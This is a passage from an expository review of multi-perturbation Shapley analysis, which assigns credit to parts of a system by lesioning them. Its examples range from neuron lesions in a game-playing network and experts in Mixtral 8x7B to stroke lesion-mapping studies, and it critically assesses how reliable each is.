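The wiring explains the results for the two connections. Neuron 0 stands for "do nothing". Input from neuron −4 excites it, and the self-connection holds it down. If we cut the self-connection, neuron 0 wins the competition between actions too often, and the player freezes. If we cut the input as well, nothing excites neuron 0 and the score recovers. In a simplified version, performance is 1 if the player keeps moving and 0 if it freezes:

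| Self-connection | Input from −4 | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 1 |
| Intact | Cut | 1 |
| Cut | Intact | 0 |
| Cut | Cut | 1 |

The self-connection adds nothing when it joins first and 1 when it joins after the input, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The input subtracts 1 when it joins first and changes nothing when it joins after the self-connection, so its value is −0.5. The two values sum to 0, so losing both is harmless.

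A similar effect occurs in cats, where damage to the visual cortex on one side impairs vision and a second lesion, in the superior colliculus on the other side, can partly restore it. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect. One theory is that the second lesion removes inhibition from a competing region. In the game-playing network, a simple arrangement of competing units is enough to produce such an effect.

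Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions gave biased results and that MSA was more accurate, but their comparison can't establish this because they had no independent list of correct contributions. Both the single-lesion and MSA results are true of the network. The single lesion is the right measure of what happens if neuron 0 fails in a working network, and it shows that little happens.

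The self-connection also doesn't fully explain why neuron 0 ranked first. Lesioning neuron 0 always removed both its self-connection and its input, and this did little harm in an otherwise intact network. Its high score must therefore come from combinations in which other neurons were also lesioned, which the paper doesn't analyse.

The single lesions that most changed the correlations between neurons' activity also tended to lower the score the most, whereas the Shapley values showed no such relationship with the changes in correlation. Someone who took the agreement between the two single-lesion measures as confirmation would have been more confident that neuron 0 was unimportant.

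### Contributions and recorded activity

A decoder receives recorded activity, so its attributions can match MSA only to the extent that activity reflects contribution. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues tested whether it does in a small recurrent network trained to continue a chaotic time series (*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, 2024). They lesioned combinations of its neurons and calculated each neuron's contribution to the output at every moment.

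A neuron's contribution often looked very different from its activity. One neuron's activity barely fluctuated, yet it contributed a large part of the output because later stages of the network amplified and transformed its signal. The researchers showed how this can happen with a sum of 30 sine waves. Each wave's contribution to the sum was the wave itself, but when they passed the sum through a function that squashes large values, each contribution became distorted in a way that depended on the other 29 waves.

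A decoder trained on noisy recordings from that network might ignore the faint neuron, and a faithful attribution would then give it no credit.

### Experts in a language model

MSA is easier to apply to artificial networks because researchers can test any combination of lesions. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, extended it to much larger networks, including the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Each of Mixtral's 32 layers has eight subnetworks, called experts, and uses two of them for each piece of text. The researchers scored all 256 experts on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. With 1,000 random orders, the calculation took almost nine days on one graphics processor.

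One expert in the first layer dominated in every area. Removing it cut average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference.

Dixit and colleagues then tested the arithmetic scores on a different task, school maths word problems. The intact model solved about 65% of them. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring one. Removing the 40 highest-scoring experts reduced accuracy to zero. Because the scores were computed on other problems, this is good evidence that they capture something general about which experts the model needs for arithmetic.

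The scores are less informative about how much damage a particular lesion would do to the intact model. When an expert joins in a random order, half of the other experts are missing on average. If losing 40 important experts stops the model from working, many of the sampled combinations probably left it barely able to do the tasks. Dixit and colleagues also acknowledge that individual scores can't show when two units do the same job, and that MSA identifies what a unit contributes but not how.

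The same paper used MSA on a network that generates pictures of faces, scoring each filter's contribution to every pixel. When the researchers removed a group of filters that contributed to brown hair, the faces became blond. Removing the filters for teeth produced smiles with closed lips. In both cases, the network replaced the missing feature with a plausible alternative rather than simply leaving it out.

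### Stroke patients and missing combinations

No hospital can find patients with every combination of lesions, and the problem is already severe with eight regions. In *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) used scans and symptom scores from 148 stroke patients. They divided each side of the brain into eight regions, which makes 256 combinations per side, but had only 77 patients for the left side and 72 for the right.

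MSA also requires each region to be either lesioned or intact, but a stroke usually destroys only part of a region. The researchers counted a region as lesioned if its damage exceeded the median among patients with any damage there. Many patients then had the same pattern, so only 37 different combinations occurred on the left and 40 on the right. The researchers therefore trained a model to predict symptom scores from lesions and used its predictions for all 256 combinations.

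The resulting Shapley values describe that model. They are closely related to SHAP values, with damaged regions as the inputs, and they have the same problems with correlated inputs and with combinations of inputs unlike those in the model's training data. If strokes usually damage two regions together and the model attributes the effect to the wrong one, MSA will too.

Zavaglia and colleagues found that the choice of training data could greatly change the results. They trained one version of the model on the percentage of each region destroyed and another on whether each region was lesioned or intact. The two versions' rankings of the eight regions had correlations of −0.21 on the left and −0.05 on the right. With a different type of model, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.46. Correlations over eight regions are imprecise, but the first pair is far too low to trust a ranking without first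 knowing which model is right.

By contrast, Shapley values from 100 sampled orders correlated closely with those from all the combinations (0.98 and 0.95). Most of the uncertainty therefore came from the fitted model, and sampling more orders would not reduce it.

The predictions were also fairly inaccurate. Patients' actual symptom scores ranged from 0 to 21, and even with the settings the researchers recommend, the model came within three points of the actual score only 54% of the time on the left and 53% on the right, compared with 36% and 34% by chance.

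### Deficits planted in real lesion maps

MSA can be tested on patients' lesions by simulating deficits whose cause is known. In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) divided the brain into 41 areas and simulated deficits from the real lesions of 581 stroke patients. In the simplest test, they assigned a deficit to every patient whose damage in one chosen area exceeded a threshold. In graded tests, simulated performance fell in proportion to the damage.

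MSA was compared with standard lesion mapping, which takes one brain area at a time and compares patients who have damage there with patients who don't. A stroke damages tissue supplied by the affected blood vessel, so neighbouring areas are often damaged together, and standard mapping tends to identify all of them as contributing even when only some do. Accuracy in the table is the share of areas that a method correctly identified as contributing or not contributing.

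| Planted deficit | Standard mapping, accuracy | MSA, accuracy | MSA, misplaced credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One area, all-or-nothing | 48% | 100% | 0% |
| One area, graded | 46% | 95% | 7% |
| Two areas, either suffices | 47% | 93% | 12% |
| Two areas, both required | 35% | 100% | 0% |
| Two areas, graded, "redundant" | 33% | 64% | 19% |
| Areas 39 and 44, graded, "redundant" | 29% | 33% | 20% |

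Adjusting for stroke size raised standard mapping's accuracy in the first test to 71%, still well below MSA's. Researchers have suggested areas 39 and 44 as possible sites for spatial neglect, a condition in which patients ignore one side of space.

MSA's poor accuracy in the last two rows comes entirely from false positives. It always found the planted areas, but when these were areas 39 and 44, it also gave some credit to about 27 of the 39 other areas. Most of these scores were small, but in the tests without added noise, any non-zero MSA score for another area counted as an error. The share of misplaced credit is more informative, and it was 20% for MSA against 89% for standard mapping.

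The label "redundant" is misleading in the graded tests. Performance there was the average of how intact the two areas were, so damage to either area always lowered it, by an amount that didn't depend on the other. MSA therefore did worst on deficits with no interaction between the areas. The likely cause is the fitted model, a regression tree, which bases its predictions on a series of yes-or-no questions about the damage. A tree can only approximate a smooth decline in steps, and it may use correlated areas to do so.

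The all-or-nothing deficits suited the tree much better. The tree splits cases by whether damage to an area is above a threshold, the same kind of rule that defined the planted deficit, so a single split could reproduce that deficit perfectly. MSA's 100% is therefore weak evidence about real symptoms, which may not follow such a simple rule.

Much of the advantage over standard mapping seems to come from considering all areas together rather than from Shapley values in particular. Zavaglia and colleagues also tested a method that fits a similar model, leaves out one area at a time and measures how much worse the predictions become. This method was about as accurate as MSA in most tests, although MSA did better on some graded pairs.

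They also prepared the training data in two or three ways for each of these methods and kept whichever gave the highest accuracy. The paper seems to imply that they judged accuracy against the planted answer. If so, this made both methods look better than they would with real patients, for whom nobody knows the answer. Noise was also a problem. When the researchers added 50% noise to deficits in which either area sufficed, MSA's accuracy was still 97%, but 53% of its credit went to the wrong areas.

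### Real symptoms after a stroke

In a reply in the same journal, *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology*, Sperber and Umarova (2024) agree that standard mapping is too unspecific but doubt that the newer methods will work as well on real symptoms. They tested a lasso model, which gives most regions a weight of zero, on data from 180 stroke patients. When they simulated a deficit that depended on one of 116 regions, the lasso identified that region almost perfectly, even though it does not use Shapley values. When they used the patients' real scores for attention and for copying shapes, the regions it selected varied drastically from one random sample of 120 patients to the next.

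Sperber and Umarova suggest several reasons. The samples may be too small, or the real deficits may depend on many regions, or on fibre tracts that the atlas doesn't cover. Damage in different places is also so strongly correlated that a few dozen patterns account for almost all the variation across more than 900,000 points in the brain. If damage to one region causes a deficit, damage to its neighbours predicts the deficit almost as well, and many models will fit the data.

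They did not run MSA on the real scores, so they haven't shown that its results would be equally unstable. But MSA also needs a fitted model, and averaging that model's predictions over more combinations can't reveal which of two regions caused a deficit if strokes nearly always damage both.

In *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, Toba, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) applied MSA to movement, whose anatomy is well understood. They studied 272 patients six months after a stroke, 30 of whom had weakness in the left arm or leg. They divided the brain into 150 regions and fibre tracts and treated the rest as one more region. They then fitted a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and repeatedly discarded the regions with the smallest MSA scores. This left three tracts on the right side: the corticospinal tract (which carries movement commands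 towards the spinal cord), the internal capsule, and a pathway from the cortex to the cerebellum.

A neurologist would expect the first two, since damage to either can cause weakness on the opposite side of the body. But the corticospinal tract runs through the internal capsule, and damage to the two was strongly correlated, so the data give little basis for dividing the credit between them. Toba and colleagues acknowledge that correlated damage might also explain the third tract's score.

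Primary motor cortex is missing from the list, although it sends many of the commands that the corticospinal tract carries. The researchers suggest that patients may have recovered from damage there within six months, or that the strength test was too coarse to detect clumsy fingers. They also note that only ten patients had lesions in the region that included this cortex. A model can't learn much from ten cases, so the omission is poor evidence that movement doesn't depend on motor cortex.

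The forest predicted weakness correctly in 95% of patients. The researchers compare this with a chance level of 80%, which they calculated by shuffling the labels. However, 242 of the 272 patients had no weakness on the left, so always answering "no weakness" would have been correct for 89% of them. The forest beat that figure by six percentage points rather than 15.

MSA then required much harder predictions from the forest. It adds the 151 regions in random order, so when a given region joins, about 75 others are still missing on average, and MSA treats each missing region as completely destroyed. No patient in the study could have had damage like that. The forest had also learned from percentages of damage, and this kind of training had greatly changed the rankings in the earlier study of 148 patients. Toba and colleagues themselves warn that MSA depends heavily on the fitted model when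 the real data are incomplete.

An experimenter who can reversibly silence a few regions could compute Shapley values without a fitted model. Cooling four regions of one animal's cortex in all 16 combinations would give exact Shapley values for its performance, provided the cooling stayed within each region and the animal didn't adapt between sessions. Exact Shapley values could also be calculated for a decoder trained on recordings from the same four regions, by replacing its inputs in the same 16 combinations. The two sets of values could differ even if both were correct, because they divide up the performance of the animal and the decoder respectively.
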